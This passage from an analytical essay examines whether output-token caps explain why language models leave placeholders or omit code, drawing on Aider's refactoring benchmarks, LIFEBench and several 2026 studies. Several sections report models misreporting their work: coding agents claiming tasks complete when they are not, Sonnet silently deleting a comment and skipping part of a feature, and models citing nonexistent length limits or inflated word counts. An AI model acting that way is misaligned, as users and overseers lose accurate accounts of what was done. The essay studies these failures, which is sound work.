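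The models, and Llama in particular, sometimes deleted code that had nothing to do with the migration. Islam and colleagues speculate that this was an attempt to save output because of the token limit. They didn't count these deletions, since the table includes only removals of code that the migration was supposed to change, but they report that the deletions made many of their tests fail.

Llama had the lowest token limit, 8,192, and deleted the most unrelated code, which fits their explanation. But the limit probably came from the service that ran the model, because the study lists Llama's own context window as 128,000 tokens. The prompt didn't mention the limit, and Meta is unlikely to have trained the model to expect it. The deletions also appeared in answers that fit within the limit. A learned habit of writing short answers could still explain them, as could a poor ability to copy code.

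A simpler explanation is that a model could take "the modified code" in the prompt to mean only the parts it had modified. A person would easily understand such an answer, but the researchers replaced the project's original file with each answer, so any code the model left out was deleted. Repeating the experiment with "return the complete file" in the prompt would show how much of the deletion came from this ambiguity.

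Large files produced a different error. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often migrated the beginning of a file, then wrongly stated that the rest needed no changes. This statement looks like a placeholder for unchanged code, but the code it replaces still needed to be migrated. A merging tool would make the error worse by restoring the old code, leaving a file that used the new library in one part and the old library in another.

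Either budgeting or trouble with long text could cause this error. A model trying to save space might say the rest is unchanged without checking, and a model that handles long text badly might miss later uses of the old library. The two could also work together, with the false statement giving the model an acceptable way to finish early. At 10 tokens a line, 16,384 tokens is about 1,600 lines, so files well below that length would be the most informative, but Islam and colleagues don't break the error down by length.

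### Missing functions in commented code

In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) removed the comments from the source files of nine C and C++ libraries and asked five models to write new comments. The code was supposed to stay the same, so any code missing from an answer was code the model had failed to copy.

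To measure this, they removed the comments and blank space from both versions and compared what was left:

completeness ratio = size of the generated file / size of the original file

If a model returned 450 of 600 equally long lines, the ratio would be 0.75. The models' ratios fell steadily as the files got longer. Codestral 25.01 and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, GPT-4o did better, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did best.

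The models also differed in what they left out. DeepSeek-R1 replaced function bodies with `{...}`, as a person might when abbreviating a function in C. Both DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral dropped whole functions. The three OpenAI models kept the main code but removed macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it translates the program. Mitra and colleagues mention these omissions when discussing their study's limits, but don't count how often each kind occurred.

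Their results are still the clearest evidence that the form of an omission depends on the model. All five models had the same task, but only DeepSeek-R1 is described as marking its gaps. The `{...}` is hard to explain as a copying error, because the model kept the function's opening line and abbreviated the rest in the usual way. The missing functions could come from weak copying, budgeting or both. The macros may have another cause, because the researchers expanded each file's headers before giving it to the models. This added a lot of supporting code, which a model might reasonably consider irrelevant to the comments.

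### One function at a time

Liu and colleagues provide the most useful counts of omissions in long code. Besides measuring how omissions increased with length, they had GPT-4o translate three parts of Linux in a single pass, then compared the results with those of *LLMigrate*, which translates one function at a time:

| Part of Linux | Lines | Functions from elsewhere that it uses | Incomplete functions, single pass | Incomplete functions, one at a time |
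|---|---|---|---|---|
| math | 809 | 19 | 32% | 6% |
| sort | 291 | 8 | 25% | 0% |
| ramfs | 637 | 53 | 77% | 0% |

Translating the functions together made each one far more likely to be incomplete. A longer file gives a model more chances to leave something out, but that can't explain the increase, because the last two columns would be about the same if each function had the same risk of omission in both conditions.

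Budgeting and weak handling of long text both predict this, because splitting the file shortens both the model's input and its output. Length alone doesn't easily explain the differences between the three parts. The ramfs code is about a fifth shorter than the math code, yet its share of incomplete functions was more than twice as high. It relies much more on code from elsewhere in Linux, which probably makes it harder to translate. The sort code would take only about 2,900 tokens at 10 tokens a line, but a quarter of its functions were incomplete.

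This is weak evidence against budgeting because there are only three parts. But it suggests that difficulty matters as well as length, and that GPT-4o omits code from answers that would easily fit under a 4,096-token cap.

### How common are placeholder comments?

There seems to be no large published count of placeholder comments in model-written code. Several studies from 2026 measure closely related things.

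*TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which programmers mention using AI and admit that the code needs more work. In 17 of them, a required feature was missing or incomplete, and another 17 concerned testing. One reads "Skeleton of tests written by ChatGPT, write tests", so ChatGPT apparently supplied only an outline. The study can't show how often models leave gaps, because people wrote these comments, and only about code they knew to be unfinished.

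Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 cases where a programmer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. None of the study's seven main categories is specific to placeholders. The misreporting category could include an agent that wrote a "TODO" and called the task finished, but it also covers many agents that made a different mistake. The method also misses any unfinished code that the programmer didn't complain about.

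*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 110 of roughly 340 false or misleading claims overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent had to turn a text field on a web page into a drop-down menu. It reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields. The unfinished work was in old code that the agent hadn't updated, so a search for placeholder comments would not find it.

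The experiment in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* could be adapted to count placeholders properly. The researchers removed function bodies from real projects, had four agents write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests, because they wanted to study working code. That would have removed most functions with placeholders, so even a complete count from this experiment would be too low. A better count would use the agents' first attempts, before any tests, and record the length of each file.

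## What did coding tests of models with 4,096-token limits find?

GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all launched with an output cap of 4,096 tokens, and programmers used all three with the same coding tool, Aider. Their use in 2023 and 2024 was therefore something like a natural experiment on the cap. If the cap caused placeholders, the three models should have left out code at similar rates. All three are now long out of date, but the results concern code directly.

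### A test of moving code

Aider's makers already had a benchmark of 133 short Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. Most need only a few dozen lines of code, and GPT-4 Turbo typically wrote placeholder code in two or three of them, or about 2%. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

After the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023, Aider built a second benchmark entirely from refactoring tasks in large files. A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for methods, which are functions that belong to a class. It kept methods with roughly 100 to 250 or more elements of program structure, in classes with at least twice as much code as the method. It also excluded methods that used `self`, the variable a method uses to access the rest of its object, so that the code would work outside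 the class.

The script found 89 suitable methods. In each task, the model has to move one method out of its class, keep its name and update every call to it. An equivalent task in the shop program would be moving `apply_discount` out of an `Order` class. The model has almost nothing new to write, so missing code is nearly always code that already existed.

Software then checks the edited file:

1. It must be valid Python.
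2. The function must now exist outside the class.
3. The function must have about as many elements as the original method.
4. The class must still exist, and must have shrunk by about the size of the method.

A comment in place of the method's body fails the third check, and one in place of the class's other methods fails the fourth. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the new code works, and Aider calls them a "basic sanity check".

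Aider picked these tasks because they provoke laziness, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholders in everyday use.

### Search-and-replace blocks and diffs

Aider tested the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, and the GPT-4 of June 2023 in two edit formats:

| | Search-and-replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo: tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
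| GPT-4 Turbo: tasks with lazy comments | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| June GPT-4: tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

A unified diff marks each removed line with a minus sign, each added line with a plus sign and each unchanged line with a space. Diffs normally include line numbers too, but models get these wrong, so Aider tells them to leave the numbers out.

GPT-4 Turbo had the same cap and the same 89 tasks in both formats. The cap therefore can't explain why lazy comments appeared in 12 tasks with one format and 4 with the other. (With counts this small, Aider's headline figure of "3X less lazy" is only approximate.)

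The rise from 20% to 61% measures elision much less directly. It amounts to about 36 extra passes, and eight fewer lazy comments would explain only eight of those, even if every lazy comment caused a failure. Some of the other failures may have been silent omissions, but many were probably editing errors, such as a search block that didn't match the file.

Aider's other experiments show how common editing errors were. When Aider switched off the software that tolerates imperfect diffs, errors on the Exercism exercises rose ninefold. Errors also rose by 30–50% when Aider stopped telling the model to rewrite whole functions instead of individual lines.

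Omissions and editing errors can overlap. Aider found that GPT-4 sometimes left out lines it wasn't changing inside a diff. The diff then no longer matched the file, so the omission could appear as an editing error. One of Aider's measures of laziness counts new comments containing "…", so it would miss a comment like "rest unchanged" that has no ellipsis. For its later benchmark runs, Aider records lazy comments, malformed responses and syntax errors separately, which makes the results easier to interpret.

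### Why did diffs help?

Aider's explanation is that a model writing a diff behaves as if a program will read it, and programs can't follow informal instructions such as "add logic here". This fits the idea that models learned placeholders from explanations people wrote for each other. But programs read search-and-replace blocks too, so this is probably not the full explanation. Models have also seen many diffs in training, and most of them must have been complete for anyone to apply them.

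Saving space is a poor explanation. In either format, the model has to write a method out twice to move it, once to remove it and once to add it. Telling the model to rewrite whole functions also tends to make diffs longer. In Aider's example, which renames a variable in a five-line function, the shortest diff is eight lines and the recommended one is ten.

Aider also tested some of the emotional appeals that users were recommending at the time. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. Scores fell in both formats. A user with no hands can't paste in missing code, so the prompt should have helped if the model's use of placeholders depended on the user being able to fill them in. But Aider reports only overall scores for this test, so the appeals may have reduced placeholders while causing more editing errors.

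### Would a complete answer have fit?

The benchmark's method sizes allow a rough estimate of how long a complete answer would be. Take this line from the shop program:

```python
order.total = order.total * (1 - rate)
```

Python's parser splits it into 11 elements, or 16 with the labels that record whether the program is reading or setting each value. The line is about a dozen tokens, so one element corresponds to roughly one token. Comments and documentation add tokens but hardly any elements, so two tokens per element is a cautious estimate. For a 250-element method, that gives:

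| Part of the answer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The old method, to remove it from the class | 500 |
| The new function | 500 |
| Updated calls, surrounding lines and a short explanation (assumed) | 300 |
| Total | 1,300 |

This is less than a third of the cap. A method would need about 950 elements before a complete answer reached 4,096 tokens. Aider's range has no upper limit, so a few of the 89 methods may be that long, and some of the 12 lazy comments could come from those. For most of the tasks, though, GPT-4 Turbo could have written a complete answer well within the cap.

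The answer would have been far longer if Aider had required the model to return whole files. About 25 of the 89 files were too long for the June GPT-4's 8,192-token context window, and returning one of those in full would take roughly twice the 4,096-token cap.

GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in about 2% of the short exercises, which need a few hundred tokens, and in 13% of the refactoring tasks, which need perhaps 1,300. Placeholder use seems to rise with length in these tests, consistent with the first prediction, but the rise occurs well below the 4,096-token cap. The refactoring tasks also involve much more copying, which could explain the difference on its own.

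Length limits could have caused most of these comments only through a habit learned in training. If GPT-4 Turbo's training rewarded placeholders when a programmer wanted a long file back in full, the model might associate placeholders with long files in the prompt and use them even when the edit is short. It might also use them less often in diffs if the rewarded answers were ordinary code. This would produce Aider's results, but so would a habit learned from tutorials and forum answers, with no length limit involved.

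One way to test this would be to put the same method in a 200-line file and a 1,000-line file. The edit would be the same length in both, so more placeholders with the longer file would suggest the model was reacting to input length.

### Older models without the separate cap

The June 2023 GPT-4 had no separate output cap, yet it gained 33 percentage points from diffs, nearly as much as GPT-4 Turbo's 41. The cause of the difficulty with search-and-replace blocks was therefore not specific to models with a 4,096-token cap.

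The June model could score at most 72%, because about 25 of the 89 files didn't fit in its context window. On the other 64, it passed about 36% of the tasks with search-and-replace blocks and 82% with diffs. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's scores on all 89 files, because the shorter files were probably easier.

The June model also often had less room than GPT-4 Turbo, because the file and the answer had to share its context window. A 1,300-token answer would fit alongside a 6,000-token file but not a 7,000-token one. If a shortage of room causes placeholders, they should be most common with files that barely fit, but Aider published lazy-comment counts only for GPT-4 Turbo.

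GPT-3.5 was even more constrained. According to Aider (2024), it couldn't use diffs and had to return whole files, which limited the version with a 4,097-token window to about 200 lines. GPT-3.5 also left code out. In release 0.11, before GPT-4 Turbo existed, Aider strengthened its GPT-3.5 prompt against "skipping/eliding code". According to the release notes, the benchmark score didn't get worse, but they don't mention whether the new prompt worked.

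Aider's developers were dealing with models leaving out code before OpenAI introduced the separate 4,096-token output cap, so the cap can't have originally caused the omissions. GPT-3.5's small context window may have contributed to them.

### Later versions of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released two more versions of GPT-4 Turbo in the first four months of 2024 and kept the cap at 4,096 tokens. OpenAI said the January version should reduce "laziness", but a thread on Cursor's forum, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, reports that it did worse than the November version on Aider's laziness benchmark. The January version wasn't weak at coding, since its first-attempt score on the Exercism exercises was about the same as Claude 3 Opus's 54.1%.

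The April version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, did worse again. It scored 34% on the refactoring benchmark, according to *gpt 4 turbo with vision is a step backwards for coding*, Best of AI's summary of Aider's results. Aider called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models and kept the November version as its default.

The April version also scored 62% on the Exercism exercises, the lowest of any GPT-4 model up to then. It can't have been far behind its predecessors, though, because Opus had scored 68.4% on those exercises in March, only a few points more than GPT-4 Turbo. On the refactoring tasks, the April version scored little more than half of the November version's 61%. A general decline in coding ability would probably have affected both benchmarks more evenly. The cap had not changed, but the model seems to have got worse at handling large files or copying code.

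These comparisons use the overall score, which reflects all editing errors. The April version failed about 59 of the 89 tasks, and there is no published count of how many of those failures involved a placeholder.

The same problem affects the comparison with Opus. Best of AI reports that Opus led Aider's refactoring leaderboard in May 2024 with 72.3%. Aider normally used search-and-replace blocks with Opus, and the first GPT-4 Turbo passed only 20% of the refactoring tasks in that format. The two models thus had the same cap but got very different results on the same benchmark, apparently in the same format.

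Opus's high score does not necessarily contradict the second prediction, that models with the same cap should omit code at similar rates. GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments in only 13% of the tasks, and Opus failed 28% of them. In principle, Opus could have written as many placeholders as GPT-4 Turbo and still got its high score by making far fewer editing errors.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs into the cap

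Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 with the same cap, and Aider's users soon noticed a different problem. One of them, vessenes (2024), reported it in *Sonnet 3.5 is using a lot of output tokens*, issue 705 on Aider's GitHub page. Aider showed that Sonnet had hit its 4,096-token limit after only 3,220 tokens, but Anthropic's records showed that it had written exactly 4,096. Aider's estimate was about a fifth too low because Anthropic hadn't published the software that divides text into tokens for its newer models.

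Paul Gauthier, who created Aider, was surprised that anyone reached the cap, since 4,096 tokens is hundreds of lines of code. Some users did need edits that long. One had to add two arguments to a function and correct every call to it throughout a program. Another user sent a log of a truncated answer and said he hadn't asked for anything like hundreds of lines.

Gauthier found that Sonnet copied large amounts of code it wasn't changing. When he asked it to change two lines far apart in a large file, it wrote a single block that included everything in between. If the lines were 200 apart, the search and replace halves would each have about 200 lines, and the edit would take around 4,000 tokens, while two small blocks might take 100.

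He also remarked that Opus and all of OpenAI's models had the same cap, but "literally no one" had reported the problem before Sonnet. (One user in the thread said that DeepSeek Coder, a Chinese model, did it too.)

Gauthier first told Sonnet in Aider's prompt to copy less. He strengthened the instruction within days, but users kept hitting the cap. He then adopted users' suggestion to send the partial answer back as a prefill so that Sonnet would continue it. This worked, and Aider released it in early July. One of the most persistent complainers was now refactoring "files of any size". Anthropic doubled the cap two weeks later (Willison, 2024).

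The same user had earlier tried to solve the problem by lowering the cap. He entered a limit of 3,072 tokens in Aider's settings, found that the errors stopped, and wondered whether Sonnet would "regulate" itself to fit. Gauthier replied that Aider only printed that number. The user thought that other software was passing it on to Anthropic, but then the server would have cut answers off sooner, because Sonnet had no access to the setting and couldn't adjust its answers to fit. His result may have been chance, since he said he reached the cap only about once in every three or four exchanges.

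### What happened when a user told Sonnet about the limit

One exchange in the thread shows how a model may respond when a user tells it that it has reached a limit. The user wanted to add a feature to a Rust program. Sonnet began by adding two entries to a list of almost 100 settings, copying out the whole list twice, and its answer hit the cap.

The user then told Sonnet, mostly in capital letters, that it had exceeded the token limit and should keep its blocks short. Sonnet's second answer was well under the limit. It quoted only the first five lines of the list and made short edits to two other files. Aider applied all three edits.

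But it also did less, adding only one of the two settings and suggesting that the user might need to add "more complex filtering or hyperlink generation", which was apparently the purpose of the other setting. It also deleted a three-line comment explaining the existing code in one of the files, without saying so.

After a complaint about length, Sonnet stopped copying unchanged code, as the user wanted, but it also left part of the feature unwritten and removed some text without saying so. Budgeting would look like this, but a single conversation can't prove that the complaint caused the omissions, since Sonnet might have simplified the feature on a second attempt anyway. The user had also mentioned the limit, so the exchange provides no evidence about caps that a model hasn't been told about.

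### Why did the other models rarely reach the cap?

The contrast between Sonnet and the other models is the clearest evidence that models with the same cap can behave very differently:

| Model | Usual edit format in Aider | Complaints to Aider about the cap before Sonnet's release | Evidence about placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unified diffs | None | Lazy comments in 4 of 89 refactoring tasks (November version) |
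| Claude 3 Opus | Search-and-replace blocks | None | No count; passed 72.3% of refactoring tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search-and-replace blocks | Not applicable | No lazy comments in a July 2024 run of the short exercises |

Coding tests showed that serving a model with a 4,096-token output cap doesn't teach the model to stay within the cap. Sonnet used thousands of tokens on unnecessary code, even when Aider's prompt discouraged it.

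These results are much weaker evidence about training. A model that had learned to budget for a 4,096-token limit would rarely reach it, and GPT-4 Turbo and Opus rarely did, at least in Aider. Perhaps OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo with a low cap and Anthropic trained Sonnet with a higher one. That would fit the fourth prediction, that models trained with higher caps leave out less code, but neither company has published the figures needed to confirm this.

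Opus's results suggest a more mundane reason for the lack of complaints. Opus used the same edit format as Sonnet and did very well on the refactoring tasks, so it could clearly write complete edits. It seems to have stayed within the cap mainly by not copying code it didn't need. GPT-4 Turbo's edit format helped it somewhat, because a diff shows each unchanged line once, while a search-and-replace block shows it twice.

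The lack of complaints is also weak evidence in itself, because Opus had been available for less than four months and was expensive to use. Outside Aider, GPT-4 Turbo did reach the cap. The long answers Prokopp got from it broke off at 4,096 tokens in the month it came out, so if the model had learned to budget for that limit, it didn't do so reliably.

Sonnet's lack of placeholders calls for similar caution. The July run used Aider's short exercises, on which even GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments only two or three times in 133. It also used the new continuation feature, so the cap no longer limited the length of a complete edit. Counting Sonnet's lazy comments on the 89 refactoring tasks, with the continuation feature off, would give a much better comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's 12.

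## Did larger output limits reduce placeholder code?

The leading models' output caps have risen about thirtyfold since GPT-4 Turbo's 4,096 tokens. The 600-line file, which once had to stop at about line 409, would now fit into a single response 20 times over. It is much harder to tell whether placeholders became rarer as a result, because many models stopped long before they reached their new caps and programmers began to use models very differently over the same years. Most of the measurements are also of prose, and most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

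### How far did the caps rise?

Willison (2024) quotes the July announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output cap had doubled. *LIFEBench* lists the caps of the next few models from their makers' documentation. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Date | Model | Output cap in tokens | Lines of code at 10 tokens a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4,096 | 410 |
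| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at launch | 4,096 | 410 |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after the change | 8,192 | 820 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 65,536 | 6,550 |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o | 16,384 | 1,640 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 65,536 | 6,550 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 128,000 | 12,800 |
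| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 128,000 | 12,800 |

The rise wasn't steady. OpenAI's o1-mini had four times the cap of the GPT-4o version that followed it, probably because o1-mini is a reasoning model and has to fit both its reasoning and its answer under the cap. The highest caps may have levelled off for now, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* already gave 128,000 tokens for the model before Fable 5.1. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends for the most demanding work.)

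Coding tools sometimes cap output below the model's maximum. Qwen Code still starts with a cap of 8,000 tokens, even for models that can write 65,536 or more, and Qwen reports that fewer than 1% of responses are cut off. If that rate is typical, raising the cap above 8,000 tokens would directly change fewer than 1% of responses. A response already shortened by a placeholder almost certainly fits under the cap, so raising it would not directly change that response.

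### Do models use the room?

*LIFEBench* tested how well 26 models could write to a requested length. It used 360 tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering a question, summarizing a report or expanding a story. It combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most or at least that length), for a total of 10,800 requests. It capped output at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's maximum if that was lower.

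For requests with an exact length, they scored each answer by its relative error, *d* = (words written − words requested) / words requested:

- if the answer was too short, score = 100 × e^(5*d*)
- if it was too long, score = 100 × e^(−2*d*)

An answer 10% too short scores 61, and an answer half the requested length scores 8. Averaged over all ten lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4.

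The requests for "at least" a certain length are more useful here, because they penalize only writing too little. *LIFEBench* reports how far short the answers fell on average, which gives a rough figure for how much each model wrote. In this table, an answer longer than the request counts as exactly the requested length:

| Model | Cap in tokens | Asked for 2,048 words | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
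|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16,384 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,100 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8,192 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 4,200 | 4,600 | not tested |
| o1-mini | 65,536 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| o3-mini | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,200 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65,536 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 | 12,100 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,400 words whether asked for 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, that is roughly 1,900 tokens, or 11% of its cap. This looks very much like a learned length ceiling, which *LongWriter* traced to a shortage of long fine-tuning examples. Doubling GPT-4o's cap would presumably not have changed these answers, and even the old cap of 4,096 tokens had room for answers twice as long.

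Across these five models, the output cap poorly predicts response length. When asked for 8,192 words, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote three times as much as GPT-4o, despite having half its cap. o1-mini had four times GPT-4o's cap but wrote only slightly more on the same request.

o3-mini had the strangest results. It wrote about 7,200 words when asked for 8,192, but only about 1,000 when asked for 32,768. Its output cap doesn't explain the drop, because the longer request would have taken about 44,000 tokens, less than half of the cap, and a model limited only by its cap would have written as much as it could.

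The researchers also assessed each model at its best by considering only its longest outputs. They made 320 requests for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the cap allowed if that was fewer. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen series, met the target in the longest 10% of their outputs, and only two Qwen models met it in the longest 25%.

Even those successes are less impressive than they sound, because the Qwen models had caps of 8,192 tokens and so had targets much shorter than 32,768 words. The Claude models seem to have had shorter targets too, because their output beyond 8,192 tokens was still experimental at the time. Of the models that failed, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some of the Qwen models were limited by their caps, and the rest stopped far short of theirs.

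These models are now one or two years old, and current ones may use far more of their output limits. But several of the models in the table already had the larger caps, and the caps alone evidently didn't make them write more.

### Refusals that blame a limit

Some models' short answers cited a limit as the reason. *LIFEBench* searched the answers to exact-length requests for apologies and for phrases such as "platform limitations". It counted a matching answer as a refusal if it was under 100 words, and otherwise as a partial attempt. Both kinds were negligible for requests of up to 1,024 words. At 4,096 words they made up less than 5% of most models' answers, and at 8,192 words they averaged more than 10% across all the models. For o1-mini and o3-mini, the share was close to half. Most of o3-mini's matching answers were refusals, while o1-mini's were usually partial attempts.

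In one example, o1-mini wrote that an 8,192-word story "exceeds the capacity of a single response", then produced the opening and offered to continue later. The whole story would have taken about 10,900 tokens, a sixth of o1-mini's cap. In another example, written in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 cited the platform's limits. Its response was an outline with some sample chapters and instructions for the user to expand it to the required length, much as a program skeleton leaves empty functions for the programmer to fill in.

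These cases are better evidence of mistaken beliefs about output limits than Willison's exchange with Claude, because he had told Claude he was looking for its length limit. The *LIFEBench* prompts stated a required length and didn't mention a cap, but some models cited one anyway. Like Claude, though, they may not have given the real reason.

The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained its models to decline very long requests, since those models refused far more often than others. But they also found refusals in a base model, which had been through pretraining but no chat training, so the behavior must come partly from ordinary text. A provider can't correct it by raising the serving cap, because the model isn't responding to the real cap.

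Models also miscounted the words they had written. When the researchers asked for an accurate word count at the end of each answer, most models gave a figure closer to the requested length than to the actual one. The small model GLM-4-9B reported the requested length even when its answer was far from that length. Raising the cap will not keep a model from stopping early if it counts 3,000 words as 8,000.

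In a related test, models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. On the long requests, Qwen2.5-7B's markers were 50 to 800 words apart, while o3-mini and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept theirs close to 100 words apart. o3-mini could track its length but still refused nearly half of the 8,192-word requests, so poor counting is only part of the explanation.

### Omissions far below any cap

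Models can also leave out parts of quite short answers. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three requests with several parts or a stated length. They sent each request once as it was and once with an added instruction to be as thorough as possible, and reported five of the six combinations:

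| Model | Request | Words, ordinary prompt | Words, thorough prompt | Missing from the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explain five topics in quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | Two topics |
| GPT-4o | List 8–10 problems in AI alignment | 299 | 269 | At least three problems |
| GPT-4o | Write a 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | Two thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek | Explain five topics in quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | About 70% of the expected content |
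| DeepSeek | Write a 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

The longest of the ordinary answers is about 430 tokens, roughly a tenth of even the 4,096-token cap. GPT-4o ended its list at the fifth problem without indicating that more should follow, which in code would be a silent omission. The thorough prompt tripled the length of its essay with no change to the cap, but Ma and Liu also made token sampling more random in that condition, so the instruction may not account for the whole increase.

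In this very small study, Ma and Liu made one request of each kind and counted keywords to judge what was missing. They suggest that training on human ratings taught the models to prefer short answers, but they didn't test this. They also cite earlier work that points to a different cause, in which GPT-4o followed every instruction in a ten-instruction prompt only about 15% of the time. Even with a 90% chance of following each instruction, a model would follow all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). So a model asked for ten functions might omit one because the prompt contained ten requests, regardless of the answer's length.

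In their May 2026 benchmark, He and colleagues sent each request five times, which shows how much a model's output varies by chance. These are the results for a task with 100 sections and a target of 20,000 words:

| Model | Cap in tokens | Average words | Standard deviation | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16,384 | 959 | 326 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8,192 | 176 | 3 | 2 |
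| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,192 | 1,198 | 103 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 | 1,854 | 41 | 21 |

The full text would take about 27,000 tokens, so none of these models could have finished it in one response. But they stopped well before being cut off, with each model's average answer using between 3% and 30% of its output cap, not counting DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five answers were almost identical in length, which suggests that it stopped early consistently rather than by chance.

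GPT-4o mini's results varied by about a third of their average. With that much variation, a tester who requests each file only once could easily mistake chance for a difference between two models.

As with o3-mini, longer requests could produce less. In a separate test, He and colleagues set requirements for some sections, such as including a certain keyword. When they raised the number of sections from 200 to 500, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote fewer sections that met those requirements.

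### Evidence from code

He and colleagues also asked for a library of 100 Python functions and ran the code. They define accuracy as the number of correct sections divided by the number requested, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 3.0% means it wrote three working functions out of 100. The sample function in the prompt is about 100 tokens long, and three functions of that length would use less than 4% of Claude's output cap.

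On the same task, GPT-4o mini scored 84.6% accuracy and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.8%. Qwen2.5-7B has the same 8,192-token maximum as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if the figures are right, they contradict the prediction that models with the same cap leave out similar amounts of code.

The figures need some caution because He and colleagues also write that every model failed to complete requests for more than 50 sections, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 99.8%. Their measure also treats broken and missing functions the same, and they didn't count placeholder comments. Still, they found that models generally wrote more, and varied less, when the task was code or other structured data. They attribute this to the fixed format, which gives the model more guidance about what comes next. Results from stories may therefore exaggerate how early models stop when they write code.

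OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports some reluctance of this kind in the company's own tests of GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o. In isolated cases, the model resisted producing "very long, repetitive outputs", such as analyzing hundreds of items one by one. OpenAI recommends telling the model firmly to write everything out or splitting up the job. Copying several hundred unchanged lines of code is also long and repetitive, but OpenAI doesn't say in the guide whether the problem affected code.

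One user's experience suggests that placeholders could persist even after the output cap is raised. In *The New Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Lazy When Given Large Context*, Schmalbach complains that the later version of the model did less and less as a conversation went on. It first split the work into smaller pieces, then added "[Continue with...]" placeholders, and eventually only asked whether to proceed. Anthropic had already doubled the cap that users of the first version kept hitting. But this is an anecdote, and the example involves an article rather than code. The complaint is also about long conversations, so it may have more to do with the context window than with the output cap.

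The best comparison of older and newer models on code is Mitra and colleagues' commenting test, in which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini kept more of each file than GPT-4o did. Larger output caps could explain the difference, but so could better copying.

Aider's later benchmark runs also record lazy comments, so the results could show whether these comments became rarer. However, larger caps could not explain a drop, because complete answers to most of Aider's short exercises already fit under 4,096 tokens.

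### What else changed after 2024?

Even a large and well-measured fall in placeholders would be hard to credit to the caps, because several other changes could have caused it.

One is the move from whole files to small edits. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 extensively on a diff format of its own, and used the program that applies these diffs as part of the training. A model that edits files this way has no reason to copy out unchanged code, and so no reason to skip it. (The guide's sample diff happens to replace one unwritten-code placeholder with another: it changes `pass` to a "not implemented" error.)

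This change alone could make placeholders much rarer, even if no model improved. Suppose that models leave placeholders in 20% of whole-file rewrites and 2% of small edits, and that neither rate ever changes. If whole-file rewrites fall from 80% of the work to 10%, the overall rate falls by more than three quarters:

| Period | Calculation | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% | 16.4% |
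| After | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% | 3.8% |

Agents also work over many turns, so each response can be short. An agent could write a 3,000-line program as 15 files of 200 lines, one file per response. At 10 tokens a line, each file would take 2,000 tokens, so an agent could have written the whole program without any response exceeding GPT-4 Turbo's cap.

Many coding agents now run tests as they work. A test that calls an unwritten function fails, and the agent can then write the function before the programmer sees the gap. The finished program would then have fewer placeholders even if the first draft had as many as those of earlier models. A fair comparison between generations of models would have to count placeholders in the first drafts.

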